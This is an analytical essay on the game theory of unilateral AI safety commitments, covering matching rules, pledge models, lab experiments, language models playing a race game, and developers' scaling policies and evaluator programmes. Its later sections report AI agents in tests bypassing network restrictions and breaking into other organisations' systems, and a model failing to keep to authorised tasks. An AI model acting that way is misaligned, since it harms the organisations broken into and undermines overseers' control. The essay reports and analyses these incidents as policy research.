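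People sometimes behave as the theory of matching predicts. In Guttman's *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence*, individuals contributed more when others did, contrary to the standard prediction for simultaneous choices.

### Several rivals and one that refuses

With a third firm in the worked example at $c = 0$, each firm's payoff is the total effort of all three minus half the square of its own effort. Without commitments, each firm chooses an effort of 1 and earns 2.5. Firm A now announces a rule to B and C.

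| A's rule | Total effort if B and C both respond | Total effort if C stays at 1 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Match the lower of B and C | between 3 and 6 | 3 |
| Do 2 if B and C together do at least 4, otherwise 1 | 6 or 3 | 3 |
| Match the average of B and C | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| Match B alone | 5 | 5 |

The two rules that can achieve the most also fail completely if C refuses. B would then have to do 3 alone to reach the threshold, and it earns more by staying at 1. In a similar comparison by Boadway and colleagues, an offer that depends on the others' total contribution can be efficient, but it works like the weakest-link case, in which everyone has to do their part.

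A can avoid this by leaving C out. If A matches B alone, each does 2 and earns 3, up from 2.5. C does nothing extra and earns 4.5. A and B may resent that, but they still gain. They would gain less if C cut its own effort in response or used the money it saved to race.

Larger groups also weaken the incentive to offer matching. In one of Guttman's calculations, a hundred identical contributors who spend 1 percent of their income on the shared good would each offer a matching rate of about 0.33, while the efficient rate is 1. The incentive falls faster with group size if contributors keep part of the benefit, as when competitors can use a company's research only incompletely and after a delay. With only a handful of frontier developers, the loss from group size alone should be modest.

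### Voluntary pledges with penalties for breaking them

A related option is a voluntary agreement that penalizes only firms that sign and then cheat. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, study it in a race between two firms. Each firm chooses between safe development, which costs more, and unsafe development, which is 1.5 times as fast in their main case. If a disaster occurs, an unsafe firm loses everything it would have earned.

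Suppose an unsafe firm faces a 60 percent chance of disaster. Leaving out the small revenues along the way, the average payoffs per round from the prize are as follows, with A's first:

| | B safe | B unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A safe | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| A unsafe | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

The race between the two firms is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Before it starts, they can pledge to be safe, and the pledge takes effect only if both accept it. If a firm then breaks the pledge, the other firm or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down, but a firm that never signed faces no penalty.

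Han and colleagues simulate a population in which firms tend to copy whichever strategies earn most. At this level of risk, the most successful strategy is to match the other firm's choice and punish cheating. A firm using it offers the pledge, develops safely if the other firm accepts, and develops unsafely if the other firm declines. The other firm therefore earns 30 by declining, when it would have earned 50 by accepting.

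At the same speeds, the dilemma exists when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, firms choose safety anyway. Below it, both firms do better by being unsafe, and the voluntary pledge leaves them free to do so. Punishing every unsafe firm would suppress this beneficial risk-taking if the punishment were effective and put little burden on the punisher. Han and colleagues count this as an advantage of the pledge, but their measure of what is collectively best includes only the developers' payoffs. If a disaster also harmed the public, even a 30 percent chance of one could outweigh the developers' gains.

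When punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat, some firms sign the pledge and then break it. Punishment by an outside institution gives similar results to punishment by rivals, and weaker penalties achieve less safety in the dilemma range. The model covers only agreements between two firms, so it doesn't show whether a pledge would hold if one of five firms refused it.

### When the rule works downwards

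A leader that promises to match its rival's effort has to match it even when that effort is low. If the follower makes no effort at $c = 0$, the leader makes none either, although without the promise it would have made an effort of 1 to protect itself. If three firms all promise to match the lowest effort among them, one careless firm that makes no effort lets the other two do the same, and total effort falls to zero.

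The usual reply is to add a floor, and Buchholz and colleagues propose a rule of this kind. In *Global public goods and unilateral matching mechanisms*, Buchholz and Liu likewise find that one-sided matching can benefit both parties when the leader also binds its own conduct. In the worked example at $c = 0$, the leader could promise to do at least 1 and to match anything higher. The follower still chooses 2, and if it does nothing, the leader stays at 1. The leader loses nothing by promising this floor, since it would choose 1 anyway.

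The floor also protects the follower when the leader matches only part of the follower's effort. If the leader matches half of it, the follower puts in 1.5 and the leader 0.75. If the leader instead commits to a floor of 1 and adds half of any follower effort above 1, the follower still puts in 1.5 but the leader puts in 1.25. The leader's payoff is 1.97 in both cases, while the follower's rises from 1.13 to 1.63.

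If the leader's floor is too high, the follower has no reason to invest more in response. A follower that ignores one-for-one matching and invests 1 gets a payoff equal to the leader's floor plus 0.5, while investing 2 gets it a payoff of 2. So any floor above 1.5 leaves the follower at 1. At $c = -0.5$ the limit is about 0.83, still above the 0.67 that each firm invests in the simultaneous game. A leader that values safety for its own sake may be tempted to exceed these limits, and its commitment would then work like a fixed one.

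In a race for a prize, even a modest floor can hurt the firm that commits to it. If a firm in Han and colleagues' example stayed safe against a rival that had declined the pledge, the rival would earn 60, more than the 50 it would get by signing. The pledge works there because refusing it sets off a race, much as the threat of racing sustained mutual pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Han and colleagues report similar safety outcomes in a variant where some firms stay safe without an agreement, but the firms that punish cheats still race against those that decline to sign.

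A developer could commit to a minimum level of testing and security regardless of what rivals do, since a rival gains little by exploiting that commitment, and make only its delays conditional on rivals' behavior. The more its safety work slows it down, the harder it is to separate the two.

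## How do people behave as leaders and followers in experiments?

The models assume that a follower always makes the choice with the highest payoff for itself and the leader can count on this. When people play such games for money, some followers give up part of their earnings to hurt a leader who takes advantage of going first. Many people also contribute more to a shared good when others contribute, even when they would earn more by keeping the money.

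### Followers who punish a greedy leader

Huck, Müller and Normann (2001), in *Stackelberg Beats Cournot*, compared markets where one seller sets its output first with markets where both sellers choose at once. They ran each market with randomly matched players and with fixed pairs. Total output was higher with a leader under both kinds of matching, as the theory predicts. Fixed pairs competed less than randomly matched ones in both markets, and they partly colluded when both sellers chose at once.

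The leaders did not get the full advantage that theory predicts, because followers often punished those who tried to exploit their position. Given how followers responded, leaders would have earned much more by producing less than the predicted quantity.

The example of the two spring owners shows why a follower is tempted to punish the leader. When the leader sells 6, the follower's best response is to sell 3, which earns the leader 18 and the follower 9. If the follower sells 4 instead, the price drops from 3 to 2, and the leader earns 12 and the follower 8. The follower gives up 1 to reduce the leader's earnings by 6, and the leader ends up with less than the 16 it would have earned if both had chosen at once.

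A leader that expects this should produce less. Suppose the follower cuts its output by a quarter of a unit for each unit the leader adds above 4, instead of by half a unit. The leader's best output is then 4.67 rather than 6, and its profit is 16.3 rather than 18.

In safety, the equivalent of the greedy seller is a leader that commits to doing nothing so that its rival will do more. In the worked example at $c = -0.5$, the follower's best response is to raise its effort from 0.67 to 1. If it resents the leader and stays at 0.67, it loses less than 0.06 compared with its best response, but the leader's payoff falls from 1 to 0.67, below the 0.89 it would get in the simultaneous game. Even a mild dislike of being exploited could therefore make the leader's strategy unprofitable. The public would also lose, because total effort would be only 0.67, half the total in the simultaneous game.

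A rival has no reason to punish a leader that commits to more safety, because the rival benefits from the extra effort. The output experiments are therefore a better guide to how rivals treat a developer that shirks than one that sets an example.

### Followers who believe what they see

Bagwell's theorem, that slight noise can remove the whole advantage of going first, depends on a follower who dismisses an unexpected report as an error. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested whether people do this. They recruited 120 economics undergraduates at Humboldt University in Berlin and assigned 40 to each of three treatments, half as leaders and half as followers. Each player had two choices, with payoffs in German marks, the leader's first:

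| | Follower plays "simultaneous" | Follower plays "Stackelberg" |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays "simultaneous" | 3.20, 4.80 | 6.40, 3.20 |
| Leader plays "Stackelberg" | 1.60, 0.80 | 4.80, 2.40 |

As in the two-level safety game, the follower does best by copying the leader, and the leader gains by committing only if the follower responds to the commitment. But in this game the follower would much prefer the leader not to commit, since it earns 4.80 when neither plays "Stackelberg" and 2.40 when both do. A follower in the safety game gains from the leader's commitment, so it has less reason to ignore or punish it.

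The signal was always right in one treatment, wrong 1 percent of the time in another, and wrong 10 percent of the time in the third. Leaders wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope, then drew a numbered chip from an urn. The number determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. Followers responded before opening the envelope. Everyone played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice, so nobody could build a reputation with an opponent.

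The number of leaders who committed, out of 20, was as follows:

| Round | Signal always right | Signal wrong 1% of the time | Signal wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

At first, noise discouraged leaders from committing, as Bagwell's argument implies, at least when it was large enough to notice. Leaders committed more often with experience. Huck and Müller then ran ten rounds with another 22 people at 10 percent noise. In the first round, 3 of the 11 leaders committed, and in each of the last three rounds 9 did. The two who still did not commit said they found committing riskier because it could leave them with the worst payoff, 1.60.

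Leaders learned to commit because followers trusted the signal. In the noisy games, followers who saw a signal of commitment rewarded it 92.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than followers who saw the leader's choice perfectly. As a result, leaders in the five rounds with 10 percent noise earned about 4.55 marks on average when they committed and 3.79 when they did not.

Huck and Müller interpret the results as support for van Damme and Hurkens, who expected players to reach the equilibrium in which the leader commits almost always. The leaders' choices fit this prediction quite well, but the followers trusted the signal more than the equilibrium requires. In that equilibrium, followers treat a signal of no commitment as an error 49 percent of the time at 1 percent noise and 38 percent of the time at 10 percent noise. By my count from the round-by-round results, they did so in about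 14 percent of cases across the noisy sessions. They seem to have just believed the signal, which is simpler than following the equilibrium strategy and equally good for the leader.

The published article, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four versions of the game and also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players. That is encouraging for a developer whose rivals can see its safety effort only roughly. But the players knew exactly how often the signal was wrong and learned the truth after every round. AI companies don't know how often their information about rivals is wrong, and in many cases they don't know whether a past report was true.

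In the treatment with perfect observation, leaders committed only 77 percent of the time, which was surprising because followers nearly always rewarded them. Huck and Müller attributed much of this to boredom with an easy game, since only 3 of the 23 decisions not to commit could be explained by an earlier encounter with a follower who had punished the leader. A vague concern for fairness may also have contributed.

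This unpredictability matters when a follower has to pay to see what the leader did, because a follower who was already sure would not pay. Against these leaders, a follower who assumed commitment without looking would have been wrong 23 percent of the time and lost 1.60 marks each time. Looking was therefore worth about 0.37 marks a round, or about 15 percent of the 2.40 marks that a follower earned when it rewarded a commitment. Real leaders make enough odd choices to give followers a reason to check, as Morgan and Vardy argued in their analysis of players who sometimes make mistakes.

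### Followers who give when others give

Varian's theory predicts that a self-interested leader contributes little to a shared good and that followers make up part of the difference. It does not account for followers who refuse to contribute because the leader refused. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2010) point to numerous experiments in which many people are "conditional cooperators", willing to contribute only if others do too.

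Conditional cooperation can make going first better or worse for the public, depending on what the leader does. In the earlier example of pooled safety research, firm B values the total more but commits to contributing nothing, expecting A to supply 4 units. If A resents this and supplies only 2, A loses about 0.8 in payoff. B gets 4.2, which is less than the 8.3 it expected and the 4.8 it would have earned if both had chosen at once. B's attempt to free-ride fails, but total effort is only 2, compared with 6 in the simultaneous game.

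If the leader contributes, the same disposition produces matching where the theory expects none. In the worked example at $c = 0$, a selfish follower stays at 1 whatever the leader does. Suppose instead that there is a probability $p$ that the follower copies the leader's effort. The leader's expected payoff is then

$$s_i + p\,s_i + (1-p) - \frac{s_i^2}{2}$$

which is highest at an effort of $1 + p$. If half of all followers would copy, a self-interested leader chooses 1.5 and expects a payoff of 1.63, more than the 1.5 from simultaneous play. It could even go to 2, twice its effort in the simultaneous game, and on average lose nothing.

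Any single attempt to lead by example would still be risky, because a leader that chooses an effort of 2 earns 2 if the follower copies it but only 1 if the follower turns out to be selfish. A follower that copies also earns 2, but it would have earned 2.5 by staying at 1. A person may accept earning less out of fairness, but a company's managers would have to justify it to investors, unless they themselves care about safety or expect the favour to be returned.

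### A race between safe and unsafe development

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a game much closer to competition between AI developers. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played one race against one other person, and both acted as companies developing a technology.

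In every round, the two players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Each round also pays a small amount. Players get 1 unit each if both choose Safe and 2 each if both choose Unsafe. If their choices differ, the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe player gets 0.6. Both then see what the other did. The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth onwards, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length is nine rounds.

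Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, and tied players get 50 each. A winner or a tied player may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player acted unsafely, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. A loser faces no setback and keeps their round payments.

The payoffs below follow from these rules for a race of nine rounds.

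| What the players do | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe: each gets | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe: each gets | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One is unsafe once, the other never: the unsafe player gets | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| One is unsafe once, the other never: the safe player gets | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

At the two higher risk levels, both players do far better if both stay safe, but a player who makes one unsafe choice against a safe rival wins the whole prize. At 10 percent risk, speed and safety hardly conflict, since both players earn slightly more if both are always unsafe.

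Fernández Domingos and Han registered two sets of hypotheses before collecting data, and the data supported neither. Players did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. From the second round on, they chose it 56 percent of the time in both conditions. Their taste for risk, measured in a separate task where they chose between gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

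The researchers added the 10 percent treatment after seeing early results, and the rate in that treatment was 64 percent. The difference is statistically significant in simple comparisons but not in the regressions that control for other factors. The treatments also ran at different times, and about 69 percent of the players analysed at 10 percent risk were South African, compared with 23 percent at 60 percent risk, so part of the difference might reflect who took part.

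The findings on rivals come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Fernández Domingos and Han ran these analyses after their planned tests had found nothing.

The clearest pattern is that players responded to their opponent's previous choice. In a simple regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had been unsafe, which would raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 percent to about 70 percent. In the fullest regression, the odds rose by a factor of about 1.8 for a player who had just been safe. In the preregistered model for testing the effect of risk preferences, the factor was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.057$). The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size depends on the method.

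The evidence for an effect of race position, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was half a step further behind had about 16 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant in one full regression ($p = 0.048$) and not significant when the player's first choice was left out of that regression ($p = 0.113$). Being behind did not have this effect among players who had just chosen Unsafe. It is plausible that falling behind drives unsafe development, but the regressions do not justify a claim that strong.

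Players who opened with an unsafe choice were more likely to make unsafe choices later, with odds about a third higher in the simplest regression. The estimate was smaller and only marginally significant once the analysis accounted for the opponent's behaviour and race position. An unsafe opening may reflect what kind of player someone is, or it may set off a chain of responses. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because each choice depends on everything that came before it.

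Players' response to their opponents is encouraging for a developer that wants to lead, since it means that a safe choice makes a rival safer too. But the rival matches only partially, which greatly reduces the leader's payoff in this game. If A commits to Safe in every round and B, influenced by A's example, is unsafe in only half of them, B almost certainly wins. A then ends a nine-round race with about 7 units, compared with 59 if B had matched it fully. This happens because the slightest lead decides the race, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. In a market where a small lead gains only a few extra customers, A would lose much less from the same partial matching.

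Fernández Domingos and Han compare the results with a model in which players tend to copy more successful strategies. When success strongly influences which strategies players copy, the model predicts that they will always be unsafe at a maximum risk of 10 percent. At 60 percent they open with Unsafe and then copy their opponent, and at 90 percent they open with Safe and then copy their opponent. If everyone followed these strategies, players would always be unsafe at the two lower risk levels and never at the highest. The actual rates of unsafe choices were 64, 56 and 56 percent, so players were safer than predicted at the two lower levels and much less safe than predicted at the highest. The model fits better when success has only a weak influence and players often switch strategies at random.

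Three features of the game limit what it can show about AI companies. First, the players cannot commit to future choices. They choose simultaneously in each round and can change their choice in the next, so the experiment measures how people react to a rival's past behaviour and provides little evidence about binding promises.

In the experiment, one player's unsafe choice lowers the other's payment for that round by 0.4 units and may make the other lose the race, but it cannot cause the other a setback. In the models, by contrast, the shared danger gives each firm a reason to care about its rival's safety. The experiment's round payments also give players no reason to match each other, because choosing Unsafe adds 1.4 units to a player's own payment whatever the opponent does. The matching that Fernández Domingos and Han observed must therefore come from competition for the prize or from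 a wish to reciprocate. A shared disaster could strengthen this matching if a rival's care makes one's own care more worthwhile, or it could leave behaviour unchanged, as in Gan's model.

The stakes were also small. The prize was worth £2 in a session of about 20 minutes, while Huck and Müller's students earned about 25 marks for roughly an hour. People may be more careless or more generous with £2 than a board would be with a company. Participants also decide alone and immediately, whereas an AI developer can study a rival's move for weeks.

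### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) ran the same two-player game with seven large language models in place of people, and extended it to races with three to five players. The rules for progress, the prize and setbacks are unchanged. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the paper's authors.

The models played differently from one another, and even two that made unsafe choices about equally often could differ in how they responded to the risk, to an opponent's last move and to being behind. Individual models tended towards extreme policies, while the human players were more varied. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. In the larger races, the link between a player's rank and its unsafe choices depended on the model and the character it had been told to play.

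Before interpreting the results, Pham and colleagues checked whether the models understood the game, using 41 short questions about the rules, the state of the race and the payoffs. Some models could recite the rules well but still lost track of who was ahead or miscalculated what a choice was worth. Giving a model the correct arithmetic or relabelling the two choices could change what it did later, even though the game was the same.

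A simulated follower that matches the leader under one set of labels and races under another is poor evidence of how a company would answer a rival's safety commitment. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

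## What has happened when AI companies moved first?

AI companies have made few first moves in safety since 2023, and nobody could run a controlled trial of any of them. A rival that took the same step months later may have copied the leader or reacted to the same accident, law or evidence. The record still shows which steps rivals matched and how far.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and listed the safeguards a model would need at each level. Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI. Under the policy, Anthropic would stop developing and releasing its models if they reached a level before the safeguards were ready. The original wording, quoted in PC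 Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, is less direct: the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

Anthropic could back out by revising the policy, which it did repeatedly, or by using an escape clause. In the first version, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case, it promised to press the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle, and that it let people believe the pause pledge was binding.

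Rivals could read the policy, but they could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and often Anthropic couldn't either. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

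Other companies did publish similar documents. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", which is about right for OpenAI (December 2023) but understates the delay for DeepMind (May 2024). OpenAI's first framework had a comparable rule that it would stop developing a model if the risk remained "critical" after safeguards. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic, and say many of them modelled their frameworks on its policy. That is fairly good evidence of copying, but sixteen companies also promised governments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 that they would publish such frameworks, so the companies that published later had another reason to do so.

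To meet the standard in its own policy, Anthropic also developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated these and related safeguards in May 2025. Some other companies then installed similar classifiers, and Anthropic cites OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. Installing a filter is more impressive than publishing a similar policy, because a filter costs money and sometimes blocks legitimate customers. But it is weaker evidence of copying, because each company had its own reason to install one if several companies' models were becoming useful to weapon makers at about the same time.

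### What replaced the pledge

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge. Its main reason, repeated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that overall risk depends on all developers. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

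This argument holds that a lone pause could leave the world less safe than no pause, which is a stronger claim than that rivals won't match it. In Gan's model, a lab that almost stops still lowers the risk of catastrophe, even though its two rivals respond only weakly. Anthropic's conclusion requires an assumption the model leaves out, that a careful company at the front does enough good through its research and its influence on policy to outweigh the danger from its own models. That may be true, but it is a convenient belief for a company that would otherwise have to stop, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

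Anthropic's other reasons are easier to accept. It had expected governments to act as capabilities grew, but US federal policy moved towards competitiveness instead. It had also promised future models would have safeguards that it might be unable to build alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". A company that had promised that level of protection would have had to pause indefinitely or redefine the promise.

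Two of the new commitments to delay depend on what competitors do, and a third situation requires effort but not necessarily delay. Those two commitments apply to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or that comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
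| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Meet or exceed these competitors' safeguards, and delay until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Suppose three companies are about to build such a model, and two have strong safeguards while the third has none. Anthropic then has no commitment to delay, because it has no lead and not every competitor is careful. One careless company is enough to cancel the commitment, as in the earlier rule under which a leader matches the lower of two rivals. Anthropic evidently intends this, since it thinks a pause would do harm in a close race with a careless rival. A worried public would most want a pause pledge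 to cover that same situation.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy was also conditional, but it began with strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals fell short. Under the new policy, Anthropic begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing, the two policies could lead to much the same safeguards. But Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. The starting point matters because a company that can't tell will usually keep the safeguards it began with.

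Some of Anthropic's commitments still apply whatever its rivals do. It promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, and to publish regular reports on the risks from its models. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in other circumstances, though it says only that it "would strongly consider" doing so.

Williams and Freund defend the change on balance, but first set out several points its critics make. A pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have moved governments to act. Reporting that the risk is unacceptable while announcing the release anyway would not have that effect. Anthropic has lost some people's trust, and other companies may use its decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. It could also have offered less demanding unconditional promises in exchange,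 such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases a very capable model.

They argue in defence that a promise the company would not keep is harmful, because it gives the company a reason to argue that each new risk is small. They were also less troubled by the loss of the pledge because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If well-informed outsiders doubted the pledge while it was in force, rivals probably did too, so they had little reason to change their own plans.

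### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI included its own exit clause in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

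Under this matching rule, OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival, but it must remain more careful than that rival. Two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other, since each would have to remain more careful than the other. But the limit depends on the careless rival's standard, which might be very low. The rule also relies on OpenAI's judgement of safeguards it sees from outside, and a company under commercial pressure may find it easy to conclude that a rival has been careless.

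OpenAI added the clause six months after Anthropic widened its own escape clause. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but both companies feared being held back by a promise others had not made, and that fear alone would explain both clauses. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules, so the 2025 wording may no longer be in force.

### The promise to admit outside evaluators

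The next case of a company moving first came after a series of accidents in summer 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a UN scientific panel's findings. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

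On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He committed Anthropic, whatever others did, to giving independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has, with offices, badges and company laptops. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the essay appeared at 10 a.m., and an hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access.

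Amodei wrote in the essay that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese projects, a condition similar to the one about a lead in Anthropic's policy. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the essay would look like an attempt to have rules written in their favour. A few days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and noted that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

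Aidan Gomez, who heads Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, objected for a different reason. According to the Los Angeles Times, he wrote in response to the essay that a few powerful laboratories in one country would be setting both the standards and the speed limit for everyone. A first move can raise rivals' costs as well as protect them, and a rival that suspects this has less reason to follow.

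Both companies have since begun to carry out the promise about evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR's terms at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI are compared here.

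| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Information | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Free with approved staff; if others get in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation |
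| Publication | Anthropic has no veto; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Use of what staff tell them | METR publishes its own findings on risks, incidents and practices | Only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

The terms of METR's access at Anthropic come mainly from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

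OpenAI's other arrangements also have limits. Transluce's staff will review the company's internal alignment tests for six weeks, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can choose its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

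In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

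OpenAI matched Anthropic's move only in part. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do even this much and that it chose credible partners. The comparison also makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should, because METR is so far the only group with this level of access there. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, while an open letter from evaluators had asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the laboratory.

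Either company could end its programme, and OpenAI's would end by itself because Apollo's and Transluce's pilots have fixed lengths. Anthropic could withdraw METR's access, but this would be embarrassing because METR could say so publicly. Before the October agreement, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open during the negotiations. A leader's promise can change a good deal between the announcement and the contract, so a rival that matches what was announced may not match what was agreed.

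The terms were public enough for outsiders to compare the two programmes within days and see that the follower had done less. Few earlier safety commitments could be compared this way. Outsiders could not have measured in the same way, for example, whether one company's threshold for a dangerous model was stricter than another's.

### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their work in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic said that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use by its most capable models after one of its agents bypassed network controls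 again on 20 September. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

Rivals kept releasing models during these weeks. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run.

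Releases during the pauses are weak evidence that rivals exploited them, because a company prepares a model for months before releasing it. A rival that wanted to exploit a pause would move staff and chips, and the effect would appear in later models. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI could end them whenever it chose, so rivals had no reason to change their long-term plans.

OpenAI paused because its own agents had broken into another company's systems and it faced legal and commercial damage if that happened again, not because it wanted to lead. A firm with those reasons would pause even if it expected no rival to respond. Anthropic paused soon after OpenAI, but it had just found break-ins by its own models. The two companies seem to have drawn similar conclusions from similar accidents, rather than one matching the other.

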